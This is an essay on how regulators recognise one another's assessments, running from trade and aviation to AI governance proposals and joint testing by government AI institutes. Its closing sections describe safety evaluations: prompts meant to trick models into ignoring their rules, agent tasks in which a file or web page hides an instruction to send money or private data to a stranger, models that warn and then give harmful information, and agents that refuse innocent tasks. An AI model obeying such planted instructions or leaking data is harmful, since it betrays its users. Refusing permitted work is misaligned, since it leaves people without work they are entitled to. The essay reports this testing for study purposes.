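The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community (now the EU) and the United States covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device interferes with other electronics), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and drug manufacturing. For most of these products, a European testing body would check a European product against American rules, and the American regulator would accept the result. The two sides expressly did not accept each other's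 standards.

Each government proposed testing bodies on its own territory. The other had 60 days to confirm or oppose a proposal, and could keep a body off the list by contesting its competence with documented evidence. If joint committees could not settle a later dispute within about 20 days, the complaining side could have the body suspended. Regulators could also take a dangerous product off the market at once, provided they gave their reasons within 15 days. The negotiators had thus made it easy for regulators to stop relying on the other side, but getting them to start was much harder.

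The parts of the 1998 US-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement on telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility did go into operation. The US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* includes a series of decisions that added testing bodies to the lists. The EC-US Joint Committee also removed testing bodies under both parts in *Decision No 23/2003*.

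The electrical safety part of the agreement failed because the EU and the United States disagreed over who could inspect the testing laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves the laboratories that test electrical equipment for American workplaces. Under the agreement, European authorities would visit European laboratories and OSHA would review their findings. According to the European Commission (2003), OSHA insisted that only its own staff could make those visits. After what it described as numerous consultations, the EU suspended its own obligations through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations*. The Commission later asked the United States to accept suppliers' own declarations that certain electrical products were safe, and OSHA declined in 2010.

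The medical device part of the agreement never became operational. The two sides had three years to build confidence, but when the period ended in December 2001 neither was ready to list a single testing body, according to *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002) by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They extended the period by two years. During 2002 the FDA confirmed that one British and one German body met its criteria, and it conducted six joint audits of manufacturers with European auditors, which was slow progress for an industry with thousands of manufacturers.

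Regulators' willingness to rely on somebody else seems to have affected these results at least as much as the kind of test involved. The kind of test probably helped in telecommunications, because one laboratory can measure radio interference as a number that another can reproduce, whereas judging a manufacturer's quality system takes experience and some discretion. But it does not explain the result for electrical safety, where the tests were also fairly standard.

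Drug-factory inspections support that view, because the regulators involved eventually changed their minds. The 1998 agreement provided for recognition of these inspections after a transition period, but the FDA did not begin to rely on European inspectors until November 2017, after Congress had given it clearer authority to do so and the two sides had rewritten the terms. The FDA assessed each country's inspectorate separately, checking that it had the "capability, capacity, and procedures" to carry out routine inspections to FDA requirements, as the agency put it when extending the arrangement to animal medicines. Assessing all 28 member states took five years and ended with Slovakia in July 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*.

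For animal medicines, recognition began with 16 countries in May 2023. The FDA finished assessing the rest on 29 May 2026, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). That was 28 years after the agreement was first signed, although the two governments are allies and have well-funded regulators. The recognition covers only factory inspections, and each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

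### Aviation: relying on another country's regulator

An airliner may land in a dozen countries in a week, and none of them could inspect it properly each time. Aviation therefore started with countries recognising one another's certificates. The Chicago Convention of 1944 (FCDO, 1953) makes the country where an aircraft is registered responsible for certifying that it is fit to fly. Article 33 requires other members to recognise the certificate if the requirements behind it meet or exceed minimum international standards. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organisation (ICAO) to write those standards.

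Under the convention, a country can depart from a standard and remain in the system, but it must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO tells the other members. If an aircraft failed to meet an airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list every shortcoming. The aircraft may then fly abroad only with the permission of each country it enters, since those countries bear the risk.

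This relied on governments to report their own failings, and for about half a century nobody checked them systematically. In 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began rating whether foreign aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, met ICAO standards. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones until Mexico regained the top rating in September 2023. Such restrictions give a country's airlines a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

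ICAO began its own compulsory audits in 1999. Its auditors check, among other things, whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for fixing problems. ICAO publishes the results but cannot ground anyone's aircraft. Individual governments decide how to respond to a bad score, so ICAO can report frankly without first getting countries to vote for penalties.

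Article 33 deals with visiting aircraft. A European airline that wants to register a new American model at home also needs European approval of the design. An agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, shortens that approval process. The authority in the manufacturer's home country examines the whole design. The other authority then "validates" the approval, concentrating on unusual features and points where the two sets of rules differ, and accepts many minor changes without technical review. How closely it looks depends on how much it trusts the first authority.

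### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

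Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, which had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail about four times as far as originally planned. A review panel with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA's certification staff had not known enough about the system. A European engineer who studied only the points flagged for validation was unlikely to notice what the FAA had missed.

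China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it on 13 March. In earlier disputes, other countries had usually waited for the regulator of the country that built the aircraft to act, so this was an unusual public loss of confidence in the FAA.

EASA then set its own conditions for letting the aircraft fly again. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself instead of leaving them to the FAA, and it would review parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS. It also required that both accidents be sufficiently understood and that pilots be properly trained. Its own pilots test-flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding that November, and EASA followed ten weeks later, in January 2021. Canada also did its own review, and allowed pilots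 to silence a distracting stall warning in a way the FAA did not. In China, passenger flights resumed only in January 2023.

Despite all this, EASA kept the transatlantic agreement in force and examined later American designs more closely, which the agreement allowed. It could do this because it still had engineers and test pilots who could review an airliner, which many countries lack. In *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper for ICAO's Assembly, South Africa presented recognition as a way to strengthen regulators, and for a small authority it is probably the only affordable way to oversee complex aircraft. But if a country with no engineers of its own stops trusting one foreign regulator, it has to rely on another. The legal right to suspend recognition is therefore worth much more to a country that can do the assessment itself.

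### Shopping for a lenient assessor

If one approval counts everywhere, a manufacturer has to convince only the most lenient assessor. Suppose ten assessors each wrongly pass an unsafe product 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A manufacturer that can try them one after another has a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent, of getting the product approved. Without recognition, all ten would have to make the mistake before it could sell the product in all ten countries. Real assessors use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so the example exaggerates the difference. Still, recognition removes second opinions, and that drawback has to be weighed against the savings.

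In the EU, national authorities license private companies, called notified bodies, to assess medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a certificate from any one of them lets it sell the device throughout the EU. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented an artificial hip with a dangerous design, posed as its manufacturer, and found notified bodies willing to approve it.

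The EU rewrote its medical device rules in 2017. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. Notified bodies must make unannounced factory visits, and experts from other member states help assess the notified bodies themselves. These safeguards address the problem directly, but they are expensive. Too few bodies qualified in time, a backlog built up, and the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028.

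Shipping has the same problem, because an owner can register a ship in almost any country that will accept it. Since 1982 European port authorities have coordinated their own inspections of visiting ships, whatever flag they fly. They publish a ranking of flags based on how often they detain each flag's ships, and they inspect ships with badly ranked flags more often. An owner can still choose a lax registry, but the ship will face more delays.

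Aviation largely prevents manufacturers from shopping for a lenient assessor of new aircraft designs by giving them no choice. Boeing has to go to the FAA first, and Airbus to EASA. But the regulator may become too close to a manufacturer that is important to the national economy, which is one of the criticisms American legislators made of the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes. Whether or not manufacturers can choose their assessor, another authority has to be able to review the assessment.

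An assessment of an AI model would have to meet the same conditions before a second country could sensibly rely on it. The two governments would need a written standard for which capabilities count as dangerous and how well safeguards must work, and a joint procedure for updating it. Their testers would have to get similar results from the same version of a model, using the same tools and computing budget. AI safety institutes have begun to examine this in joint tests. The governments would also need to audit each other's testers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation partly modelled on ICAO that would certify countries' AI regulation, but its auditors could not judge a regulator without a standard. Developers would have to disclose earlier refusals, to prevent them from shopping for a lenient assessor. Each country would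 need the legal power to stop relying on a certificate at once, for example after the developer changes the model, and enough skilled staff to test the model itself. The most realistic place to start looks like sharing test results while each government draws its own conclusions, as the OECD's members do with chemicals, because governments would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

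## The first proposals for AI, 2023 and 2024

Calls for an international AI regulator became common in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many took the IAEA as their model. On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a new American agency to license the development of large models, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating*. Six days later, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a statement about AI that would exceed human ability in most fields. They suggested that governments could merge the leading projects into one, or that everyone could agree to limit the annual growth in AI capability. They also expected the world eventually to need "something like an IAEA" that could inspect the largest projects, order audits and restrict deployment.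 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported a similar body that year.

The co-founders did not explain who would run the agency or why a reluctant state would join, nor did they list refusing a training run among its powers. Critics objected that governments disagreed about the danger, that software is much harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield later replied that test results could narrow the disagreement, that training needs huge and visible equipment, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His point about equipment applies to training but not to finished models. OpenAI returned to the subject with a policy paper in April 2026. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI called it a real improvement on previous documents that were "even more floaty and high-level",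 but he also pointed to OpenAI executives' lobbying for industry-friendly policies.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues, a group of twelve that included two Microsoft employees, published a much more detailed design. They proposed an International AI Organisation that would write minimum standards and certify countries that adopted and enforced them. National regulators would still oversee the companies. The group sketched three kinds of licence as an example of what the standards might require.

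| Licence for | Suggested trigger | What the national regulator would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and releasing a frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Training plan, data, hardware and likely risks |
| An AI company | A set amount of training compute | Security, model sharing and past compliance |
| A data centre | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Chip purchases, security and customers' training runs |

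A developer would have to submit its plans before training, so this is a form of authorisation, although a national regulator would grant it. The two numerical triggers are roughly consistent. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100 chips take about 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a data centre too small to need a licence would take at least that long to train a model that needed one. The trigger for models was low even in 2023. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty times the trigger.

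Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries partly to protect secrets. International inspectors who examined the leading companies would learn how those companies train their models, and some inspectors might tell a rival government. A national regulator can keep most of this information at home, but the international organisation might then know too little to write good standards. If one company found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the threshold ought to fall, but that company's government would have a strong reason to keep the discovery secret. The group suggests handling such information as the IAEA handles intelligence, with a government briefing the agency's head and a few staff in confidence. A government could also recommend a new threshold without explaining it, though other members might suspect its motives.

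### How one refusal would spread

Trager and colleagues propose making membership voluntary and using trade to encourage countries to join. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries advanced chips or other key inputs.

Suppose a member country called Northland has a developer whose model runs inside hospital scanners. Northland has copied the international standards into its law, but its regulator has few staff and approves every proposed training run. The organisation's auditors notice this and withdraw Northland's certificate. Westland, which is still certified, now forbids its hospitals to buy scanners that contain the model. The scanner manufacturer, which is in a third country, can't sell the scanners in Westland or any other certified market until it replaces the model, so it looks for a developer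 elsewhere.

Westland's export office also blocks a shipment of 20,000 chips to a data centre in Northland. The data centre can keep using its old chips, but within a few years they will be too slow to compete. Northland's developer has lost both customers and hardware because its regulator was weak, which gives it a reason to lobby for a better one. A country that never joined would face the same refusals from the start, and each new member would add another market that outsiders could not sell to.

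The scanner is a convenient example because it has to cross a border. Customs officers never see the foreign models that many customers use over the internet, and Trager and colleagues concede that controls on software would have to develop further. One version of their import rule would also cover any product that AI helped to develop, which looks nearly unenforceable now that engineers use AI for routine work. A narrower rule would be easier to apply if it covered only products that run a model and online access to models.

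Such refusals might be legal under World Trade Organization rules, which allow countries to restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security. Trager and colleagues think a restriction might have to pass a test of necessity, which weighs the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure would do. They think restrictions based on an agreed international standard would probably pass if they were effective. That seems plausible for a ban on a dangerous model, but less so for a ban on a car designed with minor help from an uncertified chatbot.

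### The money-laundering lists

The closest precedent for grading a whole country in this way is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has 40 recommendations, for example on how banks should identify their customers. Reviewers check each country's laws against them and separately judge whether the system works in practice, using 11 desired outcomes. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Foreign banks examine customers from listed countries more closely or avoid them, so the government's failings hurt local businesses. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, passed a series of new laws to get off it.

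Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 36 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2012 and 76 per cent in 2022. The rise is encouraging, but the figures mainly measure whether countries have the right laws and procedures. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so it is hard to say whether the laws have reduced it, as the group acknowledges.

An AI certificate could reward the same paper compliance. A government could pass a model law, open an office and approve everything, as Northland did. The obvious remedy is the FATF's separate review of outcomes, which might be easier to apply to AI than to money laundering because there are few frontier developers and their chips are easier to count than criminals' bank transfers. Auditors could check whether the regulator had ever refused a run or made a company change its plans. They could also compare the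 runs it had licensed with the chips the country had imported, because Trager and colleagues' proposal would let the organisation keep a register of AI hardware.

Poorer countries may want to comply but lack the experts. The organisation would therefore monitor local companies at a government's request, leaving penalties to that government. Outside monitoring could also make a country's claims more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, observed that a sign saying a building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible than one from an inspection company. But free inspections would not give poorer countries much influence over the standards or much access to AI. Trager and colleagues therefore want seats on the governing board for states without frontier developers, and a programme to share safe AI technology. Judging by the Montreal Protocol, that programme would need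 substantial funding.

### Who would shut out the United States or China?

The FATF is less impressive when it deals with powerful countries. In 2016 its reviewers found that the United States did not comply with the recommendation on identifying companies' real owners, but the FATF did not put the country on either list.

Punishing a country also costs the punisher money. Each government would rather leave it to the others, so enforcement normally takes a joint effort. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Under this rule, Westland would lose its own certificate if it kept buying from Northland, and governments would need a joint effort to avoid enforcing the rules.

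Invented figures show how far this would go. Suppose Westland does 100 units of AI trade a year with other certified countries, including 2 with Northland. If Northland loses its certificate, enforcing the rules costs Westland 2 units and ignoring them costs it the other 98, so Westland will enforce them. Now suppose the United States loses its certificate instead, and that it accounts for 60 of the 100 units. Enforcing the rules then costs Westland 60 units and ignoring them costs it 40, so on trade grounds alone it would side with the United States. When it does, the trade left among the remaining members shrinks, and the next country has even less reason to stay.

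Trager and colleagues recognise this danger and warn that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade. By their figures, American companies attracted about $47 billion of private AI investment in 2022, more than companies in the other 14 countries in their comparison combined. Certification could probably pressure a small or medium-sized country into complying, but it could bind the United States only while the US government wanted to take part.

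China was in a different position because it depended on imported chips. However, the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so threatening to withhold them would have achieved little. Offering to relax the restrictions in return for certification might have had more effect, but American officials would have had to trust Chinese regulators, or inspections of those regulators, on a technology they considered vital to security.

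### The military exemption

The plan leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues excluded it because private companies were building the leading systems, civilian rules looked achievable, and arms control is slow and often fails. They hoped civilian inspections would produce methods that military agreements could use later.

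This was a reasonable place to start in 2023, but it left a large loophole. A government could avoid the standards by bringing a company's project under state control and calling it defence work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), which Trager later co-wrote, concluded that schemes based on market access could make civilian AI safer but would not stop a military race. Two proposals from late 2023 tried to avoid the loophole with rules that made no exception for states.

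### One developer for the whole world

In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that only one organisation in the world, an international one, should be allowed to train advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a compute threshold, for which the paper suggested 10^24 FLOP. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. In the longer term, governments would also track AI chips and deny them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

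MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to match them with designs whose safety they could prove. They would not build anything more capable until they had such a proof. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that this would be slow and that putting all the research in one place could stifle new ideas. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although each extra site would also need security.

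The more serious worry is that whoever controlled MAGIC would control the most capable AI in existence. Hausenloy and colleagues want every member to share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries that cost almost nothing to share, and suggest a neutral site such as Singapore. But receiving a new cancer drug from MAGIC would not give a country a say in what MAGIC builds next. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss stronger protections. Training might require digital keys that several governments hold, so that no run could start unless all of them agreed. Or states could put the facility somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy it if another seized control. Shared keys look preferable to relying on the threat of an attack, but they would give each holder a veto and so risk deadlock, as in the UN Security Council.

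Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then basing a treaty on those bans. The United States would have had to stop its own companies' large training runs while those companies were ahead, before it knew whether China would do the same.

### A cap on compute

*Taking control* (2023) combined MAGIC with two other policies against extinction risks from AI: safety evaluations that developers would have to pass before critical experiments, and a worldwide limit on training compute. In November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) set out such a limit in a draft treaty. Miotti had worked on the draft with Akash Wasil.

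The treaty would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop, whether civilian or military. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security rules and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it took. They would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as training methods improved.

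These limits were very strict. Belfield puts GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, at 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is above the lower limit. A single H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days, so regulators would have had to supervise people with only one chip. The ban also covered possessing and using systems, including existing ones. Members would have had to switch off GPT-4, which was already a popular product, whereas MAGIC would have kept models of that level as a starting point.

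The draft is much vaguer about enforcement. States would report where their large stocks of chips were, and promise to negotiate over inspections and an international agency. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The draft contains no trade penalties for states that stay out. It would enter into force once two states had ratified it, and a member could leave on six months' notice. A ban has one practical advantage over licensing, because an inspector who finds a training run above the limit does not have to decide whether it was safe enough. But in 2023 nobody had shown how inspectors would find such a run, and later treaty drafts contain far more text on detection.

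### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield wrote his proposal in September 2024 and posted it in July 2025. He assumed that governments would extend what they already had, and expected this to take years or decades. The four institutions he proposed are national approval of large training runs, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement, and a joint AI project between the United States and its allies.

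Access to chips connects the first three. A company that refused national oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run, and a country whose regulation did not meet the agency's standards could not import them in large numbers. Belfield took the import rule from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. In 2024, he thought the chip agreement needed the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so it would hardly affect makers of phones and ordinary computers. The chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile a decade's supply and then ignore the rules.

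Compared with Trager and colleagues' organisation, Belfield's agency would look more closely at individual companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them. It would not depend on import bans, so nobody would have to work out which AI had gone into a product.

Belfield proposed the fourth institution, a partnership of allied governments and companies, because of the expected cost of frontier training runs. He calculated that if past trends continued, a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Only the richest companies and states could afford that. The partnership would carry out such runs itself, beginning with a pilot project and gradually absorbing the remaining projects. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a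 project run by one company or one country. It would still concentrate a great deal of power in an American-led alliance, and states outside it would have little reason to find it more legitimate than an American project.

Belfield acknowledges that his chip agreement could look as unfair as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that American export controls already determine who gets advanced chips, and that under an agreement excluded countries would at least know how to regain access. This is a fair answer for the Gulf states but a weaker one for China, because he expects the agency to consist of American allies and agreements with adversaries to come last. The package could therefore do a lot about careless developers in friendly countries but little about the race that worries governments most.

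| Proposal | Who could train the largest models | Who would check | Pressure on states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Companies with a national licence | An organisation that audits national regulators | Bans on their AI products and on chip sales to them |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One international organisation | Cloud companies and member states | Chip controls |
| Miotti | Nobody | Member states at first, an agency later | None in the draft |
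| Belfield | Approved companies, later an allied project | An agency that monitors companies and data centres | Chip controls |

### When each approach could work

Emery-Xu and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement could survive if AI became decisive in war. They take three of the deliberate options seriously: non-proliferation, verified limits and an international monopoly.

Under non-proliferation, a few states keep the technology, accept some rules on its use and compensate the rest. Belfield's chip agreement is close to this. Great powers find non-proliferation the easiest approach to accept because it preserves their lead and mostly requires them to watch goods crossing borders, not each other's laboratories. Whether it would make the world safe depends on whether the members keep competing with each other. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any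 nuclear attack, extra warheads added little, so the two countries could agree to limit them. The military benefit of better AI may not level off in the same way. If every improvement brought a large advantage, the members would keep racing and cutting corners on safety, and the danger would remain even if everyone else were kept out.

Verified limits like those in Miotti's treaty would also restrain the leading states. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties going back to 1868 and found no clear case in which major powers had agreed to stop developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers banned biological weapons in 1972, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the Soviet Union still broke the ban. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in the same year, when the technology did not work well, and withdrew once the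 technology looked more promising.

For a limit to hold, other states must be able to find a violation and stop it before the violator gains a decisive advantage:

Time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

Suppose a secret training run needs 90 days. If inspectors notice it after 30 days and governments take another 40 to act, they have 20 days to spare. If better methods shorten the run to 60 days, the same response comes 10 days too late. Ordinary treaties can survive some cheating because the victims can retaliate later, but a state that gained a large enough lead in AI might be too powerful to retaliate against.

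Agreement on a limit is easier while no country is sure of winning the AI race, because a country that is far ahead has little reason to accept one. But a limit keeps the competitors close together, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that this could leave more of them near a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

Under an international monopoly such as MAGIC, inspection can be less intrusive, because any large training run outside it would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The consultants of 1946 made the same argument about uranium plants. A monopoly would work best if scale kept bringing advantages, so that one well-funded project could stay too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. It would work badly if new methods let small groups train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, or if one state took control of the project.

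Emery-Xu and colleagues considered non-proliferation the most feasible of the three approaches, though possibly not enough, and thought it was too early to choose between them. They recommended work on monitoring where advanced chips are and what they are being used for, because that would help under any of the three. Such monitoring would make smuggling harder, shorten the time needed to detect a secret training run, and show whether anyone was building a rival to an international project.

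## Government testing institutes and shared results, 2023 to 2026

None of the agencies proposed in 2023 and 2024 exists, but governments have started testing AI models themselves. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help to test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to do this work. The agreement was voluntary and had no rules for what would happen if a model tested badly. China signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the testing agreement.

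### From a memorandum to a network

The British and American governments signed a memorandum in April 2024. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two institutes planned to share information about models' capabilities and risks, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. They soon went further by testing two models before release, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published joint reports on both in late 2024. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration. But each institute ran its own set of tasks, so the reports could not show whether two institutes would get the same score on the same test.

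The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and the same ten belonged to it in July 2026. They signed a mission statement, and funders put more than $11 million into research on AI-generated content, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*. China and India have set up their own institutes but are not members.

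The network's purpose has since narrowed. In 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, as CyberScoop noted, and became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) linked the new name to a focus on measurement science. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay, because agreeing on how to measure a model is a smaller commitment than agreeing on whether it is safe.

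In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises independent evaluators on tests that software can run and grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents (AI systems that use tools and act in several steps), studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. A licensing authority would want most of these. The members plan to work on agents next.

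### The pilot: one model, three sets of scores

The network has published three joint exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for a later one up to October 2026 and found none.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, multilingual ability | 14, in the multilingual test | US, UK, Singapore |
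| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, and two cyber tests | 10 | Singapore in all ten, Japan and Australia in one each, UK for cyber |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two more for cyber | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks, and two cyber tests | 9, for fraud and leaks | Singapore, UK, EU AI Office, Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

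The pilot is the most useful of the three for judging whether results transfer, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same tests to the same model. Llama's weights were public, so none of them depended on a developer for access. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores, in per cent:

| Institute | Maths, first score | Maths, after debugging | Reading | Prompt for the reading test |
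|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on answer length. Fixing these differences brought Singapore's score into line.

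The British and American maths scores still differed by 1.6 points. If the reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8, so chance could perhaps explain the gap. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 95 per cent, however, Llama would have been exempt under the British result but not under the other two results.

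The larger gap on the reading test was deliberate, because the institutes wanted to see how much the prompt mattered. The American team spent extra time improving its own prompt. The highest and lowest scores differed by more than nine points, even though the test is old and easy for most good models. Debugging would not remove such a gap, because none of the three scores is wrong and each measures something slightly different about what the model can do.

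### Ten languages and a poem by T.S. Eliot

The multilingual exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Institutes translated about 700 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes checked its grades.

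*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, often because the model had given a warning followed by harmful information and the grader had detected only the warning. An institute without Japanese speakers could have published AI grades that were wrong for nearly a fifth of the Japanese answers.

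Canada's reviewers found that a request can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another, a problem that better grading would not solve. They were assessing answers in Cantonese for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and one prompt was meant to test whether the model would help to infringe the copyright in *The Waste Land*. T.S. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in his work expired at the start of 2016, so the request was lawful in Canada. It was unlawful in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death. Two institutes could therefore agree on what an answer says and correctly reach opposite verdicts. This matters less for the gravest risks, since no country wants a model to help build a nerve agent.

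Britain ran the cyber tests on Mistral Large, including a private one that France supplied. In the summary of *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat any of the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

### Testing agents

The 2025 exercise on agents was the largest. In the part Singapore led, an agent received a task and simulated tools, such as an email account. Some tasks were openly criminal, and a safe agent would refuse them. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. In a third group, the request was so vague that an ordinary agent could leak information by accident.

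*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent could fail by refusing an innocent task or by using a tool wrongly. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks went wrong in execution. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8 points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be chance. The two AI graders disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks, which is too often for either to replace a human reviewer.

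The cyber part, led by Britain, tested more directly which settings matter. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, started from an agreed set-up and changed one setting at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the results. One model did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments), produced almost no extra successes. The test environment had faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low.

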